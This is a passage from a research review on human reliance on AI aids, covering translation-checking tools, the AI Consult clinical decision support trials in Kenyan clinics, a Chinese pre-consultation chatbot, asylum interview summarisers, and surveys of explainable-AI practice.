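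AskQE was also tested in simulated decisions to accept or reject translations of biomedical texts, without human participants. Its score matched professional translators' judgements in 75.75% of cases, and the best competing score matched them in 68.85%. A rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed reached 74.19%. AskQE generated 3.4 questions per text on average, so this rule can rarely have rejected anything. AskQE therefore did only 1.56 percentage points better than accepting nearly every translation.

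### Physicians and dangerous sentences

Mehandru and colleagues tested quality labels and back-translation on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, deliberately including difficult ones, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated the clinical risk of each. The participants first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. They then decided again, 30 with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation.

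Physicians rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. The main measure divides that rating by 5, then adds it if the decision was right and subtracts it if the decision was wrong. The average score rose from 11.2% to 19.6% of the maximum with quality labels, but only from 7.9% to 8.6% with back-translation. Quality labels mainly helped physicians accept good translations, while back-translation was better for identifying bad ones, especially the dangerous ones.

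| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Quality label | Right decision with label | Right decision with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restarting epilepsy drugs | life-threatening | preserves only some of the meaning | 80% | 97% |
| doses of two antibiotics | high | retains most of the meaning | 53% | 94% |
| a drained knee | high | retains most of the meaning | 37% | 91% |

Physicians with labels did well only when the label was a clear warning. Of the nine translations with moderate to life-threatening risk, only two received the lowest label, and two received the highest. Yet physicians with labels expressed more confidence in their aid for clinical work than those with back-translations did (2.6 versus 1.6 out of 5).

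Back-translation didn't always help. For a sentence telling patients to avoid certain painkillers, only 31% of physicians with a back-translation decided correctly, compared with 23% of those with a label. Back-translation can also give users false confidence. In a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, described by Mehandru and colleagues, people wrote messages to book a hotel in a language they didn't speak. Back-translation made them much more confident in the translations without improving them. *INVAR-Agri* gives the number of users as 52. The two tasks differ, since the hotel customers were trying to improve their wording, while the physicians only had to decide whether to use a finished sentence.

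### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared all the newer aids in one experiment. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants imagined sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They judged whether each of 20 translations was safe to share, first without an aid and then with one of four. Ten of the translations were safe to share and ten needed bilingual review. The percentages below come from the published counts of how participants changed their decisions.

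| Aid | Bad translations withheld, before → after | Good translations shared, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| marked errors | 47% → 54% | 73% → 75% |
| language model's explanation | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% |
| back-translation | 51% → 62% | 69% → 81% |
| table of questions and answers | 54% → 69% | 78% → 85% |

Marked errors were the only aid that did not significantly improve accuracy. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the marked words meant.

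Written explanations helped participants withhold almost as many bad translations as the question table did, but also made them reject more good ones. Explanations led participants to abandon a right decision in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the question table. A user who can't read the translation can only believe or disbelieve an explanation of it, whereas the question table and back-translation let her look for differences herself. Participants still rated all three equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

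The question table had the highest final accuracy, 76.5%, but its lead over back-translation (71.6%) was not statistically significant. With either aid, people still shared about a third of the bad translations. Participants who caught a bad translation could not fix it and could only send it to someone who reads both languages.

The experiment probably makes the aids that use back-translation look more effective than they are. A language model created the errors by changing correct Spanish sentences, for example by replacing or omitting a phrase. If a change turns "mild" into "severe" in otherwise correct Spanish, a competent system will translate it back into English as "severe", which exposes the error. Mistakes that translation systems make themselves can be harder to expose, as the tablet example shows.

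### Reading a translation from an unknown language

Back-translation doesn't help the asylum official. If the original statement is in Tigrinya, translating the English back produces Tigrinya, which she can't read. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation is unsuitable for people who read only the translation, and that their question table would need a different design for these readers.

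*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people read such translations without an aid. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors followed a fictional Spanish speaker's messages to find something she had lost. They saw each message in Spanish and in English, then chose which of two pictures it described. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one message, she wrote in Spanish that she had stepped on letters and signs, but the English translation read "write letters and signs". One picture showed a floor covered in writing and the other showed handwritten notes on a wall.

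Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture significantly more often when the English was misleading, but those who knew Spanish well did not. Visitors without any Spanish also failed to notice awkward English such as "a bristle instrument", although English speakers had spotted such errors in earlier checks. The type of error did not significantly affect anyone's confidence, so people who chose wrongly did not sense a problem. Visitors compared the two texts more after a misleading translation, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users rely on a translation more because they don't know what else to do than because they believe it.

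In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people to listen to French recordings, read English machine translations of them and decide which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate model then answered a question about the passage. Participants earned up to 12 points if the model answered correctly, minus a deduction for each sentence they had sent, and lost six points if it answered wrongly.

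| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| marked errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The error marks were on English text that participants could read, and marking errors led to the most correct answers. But participants sent almost every marked sentence for translation, which lost them points. For an asylum claim, paying for a few unnecessary translations may be better than missing an error, so the low score matters less than it seems. A more serious problem is that the software used a correct English version to find the errors, and no official would have one. The French transcript didn't help people with only basic French, who averaged 34.0 points with it and 39.6 without. They also didn't learn where the system tended to fail, and sent more sentences as the session went on. Each of these groups had four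 or five people, so the differences between them are very uncertain.

### Newer systems and less common languages

Many of the error rates in these experiments are out of date, at least for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, translate 100 real discharge instructions. Physicians and medical interpreters rated the translations 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5 on average. They flagged one translation over a regional word for concussion but then accepted it.

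Results for other languages vary more. Martos and colleagues compared a Microsoft translation system with professional translators on 34 instructions from a children's hospital, divided into 148 sections. The table shows the share of sections with errors that could affect care.

| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
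| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One error changed "feeding tube" to "test tube". The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system because its staff feared that a language model would invent content, so these figures don't apply to language models. Wu and colleagues' translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions of four instructions, but found some in the versions from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot.

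More recent tests still find differences between languages. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated machine translations of medical text into eight languages above 4.7 out of 5 on average, with Swahili lowest. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a language model's translations into Tetun, a language of East Timor, averaged 4.02, while human translations averaged 4.43. Many asylum applicants speak languages with little text for training models, so high ratings for Spanish are weak evidence that their statements will be translated accurately.

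Han and colleagues' participants learned most readily from incomplete or unnatural sentences. Current language models seldom write these, so users will have fewer signs that something is wrong. Fluent output can also omit content. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations beside their sources. Some were a language model's easy-to-read versions, and others were versions the researchers had revised to keep more of the source. People rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but not reliably for difficult prose.

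Where errors are rare, the aids would mostly help choose which sentences a bilingual person should review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences are bad and people behave as they did with the question table. They would send about 160 sentences for review, including 14 of the bad ones, and accept the other six. That is far less work than reviewing everything, though people might check less carefully than they did in the experiment.

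Back-translation may become less reliable with stronger models. Mehandru and colleagues and Ki and colleagues both used Google Translate for the return step. A language model with more medical knowledge may be more likely to turn "eleven per day" back into "once per day". The risk is greater if a doctor asks a chatbot for both translations in the same conversation, because it can copy her original sentence. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* avoided this by having spoken translations checked by professional translators who had never seen the English. A doctor can use a separate system for the return step, although that system could still replace an error with what she meant.

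## Observations of systems in use

Field studies seldom report agreement and recovery rates, which require knowing when the model is wrong. Researchers who run an experiment know this because they choose the cases, but in a working clinic or office nobody plants errors and often nobody learns the right answer. Most field studies instead record what users opened, what they changed and how long they took, and a few follow the people affected.

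### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-documented system is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a year's supervised internship. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which comments on them.

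The first version, introduced in February 2024, worked only when the officer pressed a button. It could return either a full response, with several paragraphs on alternative diagnoses, gaps in the examination and treatment guidelines, or a summary of at most one paragraph. Penda had added the summary because officers found the full response too long for a busy clinic. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that officers increasingly chose the summary over the full response. By September 2024, they chose only the summary in 58% of the visits where they used the tool and only the full response in 9%.

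Interviews with staff showed that some officers used the tool only for difficult cases and skipped it when they felt sure. Any explanation given only on request has this weakness, because an officer who is confidently wrong won't ask for one.

Officers gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated. Physicians who later reviewed the advice found more to worry about. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), they examined 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the full explanation. The advice included something potentially harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8%, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful advice appeared in the officer's final notes. Helpful advice fared worse. It removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original plan in 118 visits, but in another 362 the officer kept to a risky plan despite helpful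 advice. Officers therefore acted on such advice about a quarter of the time:

118 ÷ (118 + 362) ≈ 25%

Officers' tendency to leave their plans unchanged could explain these figures, even if they did not prefer bad advice to good. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who changed nothing in such a case counted as following harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan. Officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits. The review also had no comparison group, and follow-up found no patient whom the harmful advice had hurt.

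### Alerts, coaching and faster software

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the officer can open or ignore it. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. For each colour, the model also writes a reason and suggests an action. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant whose heart defect a specialist later confirmed. We can't tell from her account whether the reason mattered or whether any warning would have made her look again.

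*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the new version across 39,849 visits. Penda randomly assigned officers to the two groups. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study. Independent physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% with it and 57% without.

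The first month is the most informative about explanations, because officers saw the alerts and reasons but received little encouragement to act on them. For the other group, Penda ran the tool silently and recorded alerts that nobody saw. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing officers the alert and its reason had made little difference.

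In March, Penda began to coach officers who rarely acted on alerts. It told each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her colleagues' and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% after that.

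But other things changed besides coaching. Penda fixed the software, which in the first month had often responded slowly and had not always shown red alerts. It also taught officers to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In the first month, officers may therefore have ignored the reasons or not received them in time. An infant with fever and low oxygen died that month, after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen them.

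The reviewing physicians judged each visit from its notes alone, which is another source of doubt. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit and the others about 490. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, and managers were watching whether officers cleared their red alerts. When GPT-4.1 replaced the physicians as rater, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written to meet one language model's criteria may also get better ratings from another. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

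In the same ratings, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A red alert was a useful warning, but an officer who took a green tick as approval would have been wrong about one time in three. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the colours gave no information, with error rates of 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

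Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that Sánchez describes among doctors who used AI in bowel examinations. But officers may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. To find out, Penda would have to switch the tool off and compare the officers' care with what it was before.

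### Better notes, similar recoveries

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a separate trial of the same tool, AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for two weeks. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

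Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others. The researchers made the trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

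A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated notes by officers who had the tool higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. It then judged whether the officer's response to each alert was clinically justified.

| What the officer did | Number of alerts | Response judged justified |
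|---|---|---|
| followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In the laboratory, professionals often followed wrong advice. These officers far more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring sound advice, if the panel was right. However, the panel's members knew what the model had advised, and people who have just approved advice are likely to disapprove of ignoring it. Many alerts may also have concerned gaps that rarely affect a patient within two weeks, which would explain why about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even though officers ignored so much apparently sound advice.

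The ratings of the notes have a further weakness because the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the patient's record. A better treatment plan in the record could mean that the officer had changed her mind, or only that she had copied the model's suggestion.

### A test for copying

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields at two Chinese hospitals. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment, and a short summary. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into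 their notes. For patients in the comparison group, specialists saw only age and sex.

The chatbot was designed to produce one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, much as Miller recommends. The published list of the report's contents includes the diagnoses but not the evidence, so specialists may never have seen the evidence. Even if they did, they had little time to read it, because they spent an average of 15 seconds on each report.

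Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot's report and 4.41 minutes without it. Including the time spent reading, the report saved a specialist about 65 seconds per patient:

(4.41 + 0.07) − (3.14 + 0.25) = 1.09 minutes

Patients also found communication easier. The specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5. They rated the version with only age and sex, a weak baseline, at 1.73.

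To test whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions without thinking, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 576 sets of notes on patients who had used the chatbot from 300 sets on patients who had not. If specialists had adopted the chatbot's phrasing or habits, the classifier should have found a pattern, but it did little better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

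The evidence is weaker than that, because a specialist can accept a suggested diagnosis of asthma and record it in her usual two words, leaving nothing for a classifier to detect. The chatbot's diagnosis substantially agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, and where they neither agreed nor disagreed, the specialist had written nothing to compare. We would expect such high agreement if both were usually right, but also if specialists usually deferred to the chatbot. Tao and colleagues could not measure agreement in the comparison group, because those patients had not used the chatbot.

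If the tool's report left specialists' decisions unchanged, it saved time without improving diagnosis. But 72 of the 111 specialists called it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions. Either the suggestions did influence some decisions, or specialists liked having their own conclusions confirmed. The trial didn't establish which diagnoses were correct, so we can't tell whether any influence was good.

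### Summaries of asylum interviews

Public bodies have published much less about how their tools affect decisions. The Home Office's evaluation of its two asylum tools mainly reports time savings and caseworkers' opinions. The tool that summarises interview transcripts saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and the one that searches country policy saved 37 minutes. Staff removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references. Fewer than half of the caseworkers who tried the summariser said it gave them the correct information, and some pointed out that the summaries did not refer them to the interview transcript.

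References of that kind would let a caseworker check a statement in the summary in seconds, but he would still have to read the interview to discover that the summary left out a threat from the police.

The pilot sensibly removed faulty summaries, so caseworkers tested a better set than the tool had produced. In routine use, someone has to find the faulty 9%. Time savings and opinions also don't measure whether the decisions were right. Appeals provide some information, but they arrive months later and mostly concern refusals. An applicant who wrongly receives protection has no reason to appeal, and one who is wrongly refused may lack a lawyer.

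Nevada's accuracy target for its unemployment tool has a similar weakness. It depends on state workers' judgement of the drafts, so the tool's score goes up if a referee overlooks an error.

### Ordinary conversations

Most people who consult a language model do so without an institution to train them or check the result. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how such users respond to answers, using 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a model's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges come from two collections of real conversations in English. One contains conversations that users shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent.

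A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Messages such as "What is your source?" counted as checking, and messages such as "The notice says Monday" counted as challenging. If the user simply continued the conversation, the reply counted as accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges.

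The answers gave them little to check. Phrases that invoked research, experts or official reports were detected in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small sample, only about two thirds of the detected phrases were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the first figure to about 21%, which is still 16 times the second. Answers with such phrases were scarcely more likely than others to contain a web address.

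The figure for links may be too low, because the collections do not preserve everything users saw on the screen. In the records from Perplexity, a search tool, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something contained no link or other source. Some of those answers may have appeared with sources that were not recorded.

The model's expressions of uncertainty had at most a small effect on what users did next. Users were 10% more likely to check an answer, rather than accept it, if it expressed uncertainty, and 4% more likely to challenge it. The association was clearer when people wanted technical help. In those conversations, uncertainty went with slightly more checking and less challenging, perhaps because someone repairing a computer can respond to an uncertain suggestion with a more precise question. Users checked and challenged answers that contained links more often than other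 answers, so links did not simply make people agree. Links may also be more common in answers to contentious questions, and Biswas and Lin do not claim that links caused the difference.

Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least 70% of the answers, so the average of 28.7% describes few conversations well. Much of the variation was between conversations, and questioning one answer made users only slightly more likely to question the next.

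Users may have checked some of the 71.3% of answers they accepted. The data do not record whether they opened a link or searched elsewhere, so someone who confirmed an answer on another website would count as accepting it. The study also excludes the last answer in each conversation, after which a user may have acted on the advice or gone to see a doctor. Nobody judged whether the answers were right, so the data can't separate sensible reliance from overreliance. Asking "Are you sure?" verifies little, because the reply comes from the same model. Most of the conversations concerned everyday matters such as writing or technical problems, and people may be more careful about a benefit claim or a lump in the breast.

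### Separating the reasons from the tool

Neither the Penda study nor the Chinese hospital study compared advice alone with the same advice plus reasons. At Penda, the written reasons came with the warning, the suggested action and the training. In the Chinese hospitals, the possible diagnoses came with a patient history that specialists would otherwise have had to collect themselves. Penda's software could easily allow such a comparison by showing some officers only the colour and the suggested action.

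Measuring the result would be harder. A standard formula gives the number of patients n that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in some outcome from rate p to rate q:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Suppose the reasons lowered treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%. To detect this, a study would need about 73,000 patients per group, and more in practice, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. If the study instead measured treatment errors found in the notes, and the reasons lowered them from 50% to 47%, about 4,300 patients per group would be enough. However, a language model can improve the notes without improving the care.

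In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and assessed both plans without knowing which was the original. The physician could therefore notice symptoms that the health worker had not written down, which someone reviewing only the notes could not do. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. The design tests the feedback as a whole, so it would take a third plan, revised after the health worker saw the model's advice without its reasons, to show what the reasons add.

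## What users ask for and what researchers study

A questionnaire is enough to find out whether people want a tool to give reasons, and most respondents say they do. Their answers are useful to designers, but they don't show which explanations lead to better decisions. Researchers could test that directly, but most papers on explanations don't report such a test. Finding out whether a tool's reasons improve care takes thousands of patients.

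### What people say they want

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi, 2026) asked 60 people about a text model that analyses patients' online reviews of healthcare providers. About 84% thought it important to understand why the model classified a review as it did, and about 82% said explanations would increase their trust.

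Agreeing with such statements takes no effort, whereas reading an explanation at work takes time. Interviews are more informative because they show what kind of explanation people have in mind. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed professional fact-checkers about automated tools. The fact-checkers wanted explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. These explanations would let them repeat the check themselves.

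Clinicians' requests are more practical. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) re-analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it in their normal work, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. A better explanation on the screen would not solve that problem, because a nurse who doubts an alert also needs someone to call.

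The need for an explanation also depends on the decision and who makes it. A nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought advice about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. Another nurse said junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

Seven clinicians in that study wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". An explanation that matches what a doctor already believes is easy to like, but it can't correct her. Four clinicians said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view, and one of them would "have to rethink" after reading one. That willingness helps when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, a plausible explanation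 could lead the same doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of AI diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. An invented example is "if your fever had lasted less than three days, the system would not have recommended an X-ray". Such an explanation can tell a patient what to watch for, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that it can be useless when it depends on changing the person's age or race.

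### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with one

In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, physicians gave the highest ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability to a written report combined with a box drawn around part of the image. The survey also included false diagnoses, and half of the physicians trusted them. Physicians who value explanations can therefore still accept wrong answers that come with them. The explanations may not have caused this trust, since some physicians would probably have believed the same diagnoses without any.

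In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) measured what makes clinicians trust a tool by asking 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 imaginary AI systems that differed in eight ways.

| Feature of the imaginary system | Effect on the trust rating |
|---|---|
| familiar interface | 0.71 |
| agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| explainability | 0.63 |
| stated accuracy | 0.10 |

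Explainability raised trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did. If clinicians respond the same way at work, a vendor could gain more trust by adding explanations to a tool than by making it more accurate.

The size of each effect depends on which versions the scenarios compared. A change in accuracy from 90% to 92% would change few people's ratings, while a change from 60% to 95% might change many. Ríos-Díaz also reports that features such as explainability and familiarity accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, and features concerning results for 19.7%. The first group contained five of the eight features, so it would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight had mattered equally. The study collected ratings of imaginary systems and did not measure reliance.

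Earlier experiments found that people could prefer the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. Warren and colleagues later partly tested what fact-checkers had requested by giving crowdworkers explanations of a model's verdict or of its uncertainty. Neither significantly changed how often the crowdworkers used right or wrong verdicts, though fact-checkers might make better use of the same information.

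Surveys can still answer some design questions well, such as whether users have time to read three paragraphs. The clinical officers at Penda who chose the summary over the full response were the best judges of that. But users usually can't report whether a paragraph led them to accept a wrong answer, because nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

### Methods that fields outside NLP use

Calderon and Reichart studied which explanation methods researchers use in different fields. They retrieved 14,676 papers from an academic search engine and had a language model select the 2,009 that used, proposed or discussed ways of explaining models that handle text. The language model also labeled each paper by field and method. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found more than 90% of the labels correct.

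They used fields outside NLP, such as medicine and economics, to represent people who use models but don't develop them. The table shows how common five types of method were in papers from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | NLP, without LLMs | NLP, with LLMs | Other fields, without LLMs | Other fields, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| other scores for parts of the input | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
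| grouping similar texts | 3.4% | 0.5% | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| study of the model's internal parts | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| natural language explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |

Calderon and Reichart give two reasons for the differences. People outside NLP mostly want to know how the input relates to the output, and care less about the model's internal parts. They also choose methods that are easy to use. LIME and SHAP come with free, well-documented software, and a natural language explanation takes only a prompt. Calderon and Reichart consider familiarity and convenience the wrong reasons for choosing a method. The rapid spread of natural language explanations concerns them because researchers still dispute whether these explanations are faithful.

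Whether papers explain individual outputs also depends on the question they study. In healthcare, 66.5% of papers did, and this is the kind of explanation a patient or therapist needs. In neuroscience, where researchers compare models with brain activity, 25% did.

Some methods that might suit non-expert users remain rare everywhere. Scores for every word in a long medical history can overwhelm the reader, so Calderon and Reichart recommend explanations based on broader concepts, such as whether the patient reports pain. Only 2% of the papers used such explanations.

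These figures describe what researchers publish. A psychiatrist who writes a paper about detecting depression in text may use SHAP to analyse the whole dataset and never show a colleague any highlighted text. The figures are therefore better evidence of which methods spread easily between fields than of what professionals see at work.

### Interviews with the people who build explanations

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) sent interview invitations to 94 people who had experience explaining text models. Fourteen were interested, and a referral brought the total to 15. According to the published list of participants, ten worked in industry and five at universities. All 15 had used LIME, SHAP or both, and 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

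Most of the developers wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs, either to win users' trust or to comply with the law. One data scientist described doctors and patients who feared opaque models, and the need to "reassure the clients". A developer with that aim has little reason to test whether explanations help clients catch more errors, and could count a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer as a success. Others used explanations to find faults, which is closer to what the methods do well.

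The interviews identified ten obstacles to adoption, and several of them arise between the builder and the user:

- An explanation that makes sense to an engineer may be unclear to a client or a project partner.
- An engineer who explains a model of medical text may lack the medical knowledge to interpret the explanation.
- Companies are unsure what the European Union's AI Act requires of them.
- Computing an explanation can take too long for live use, and the usual methods are impractical for large language models.
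- Developers have no agreed way of measuring whether an explanation is good.

For the last problem, some interviewees proposed datasets of explanations written by people, which developers could treat as correct answers. This would make scoring easy, but the score would measure how closely an explanation resembles one written by a person. An explanation could score well even if the model reached its answer in some other way, or if the explanation never helped anyone notice an error.

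Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar habits among the 34 developers and researchers they surveyed. When choosing a method, 52.9% had considered how easy or well documented it was, 47.1% its popularity and only 29.4% the research behind it. To check whether explanations were correct, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge and 11.8% ran a user study. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, whereas Dhaini and colleagues found dissatisfaction. Both findings can be true, since an engineer may use SHAP to find a fault and still consider its output unfit to show a client. People who found the methods useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

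Dhaini and colleagues interviewed no doctors, lawyers or caseworkers, so their call for explanations tailored to each kind of user comes from people who have seen users struggle rather than from the users themselves.

### Counting the papers that involve people

The most striking figure about this research is that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. It comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, who worked with a librarian to search a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "explainable AI". A narrower search for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" left 253. The researchers then assessed these by hand and found that 128 included a study with people, 109 did not and 16 were off topic:

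128 ÷ 18,254 = 0.7%

They did not examine the other 18,001 papers, so the figure is correct only if none of them involved people. The narrower search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". The second group of words did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 80 nurses" would count as having no human study unless another phrase matched.

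Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true figure would be only 7%. But they may have missed more. If 11% of the unexamined papers involved people, there would be about 2,100 in total, more than 16 times as many as they found. Reading a random sample of a few hundred unexamined papers would give a much better estimate.

The 11% comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues' audit of 617 machine learning papers, which used a language model to record whether each paper reported a user study. Their method didn't require particular phrases in the abstract. In a check of 25 answers, the model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time. The same audit of papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, the leading NLP conference, found 19.6%. They report 108 ACL papers, but the published percentages fit a total of 56, so the 19.6% probably represents 11 papers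 with user studies.

Neither audit shows whether the participants resembled the intended users. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked at this in 39 papers about systems that let people interact with a language model. Of the 18 papers from NLP conferences, 13 included a user evaluation, and only three of those 13 recruited experts in the relevant field. The other ten used crowdworkers or students, or did not describe the participants' backgrounds.

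| Audit | Papers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | included a human study | 18,254 papers mentioning explainable AI | 0.7% |
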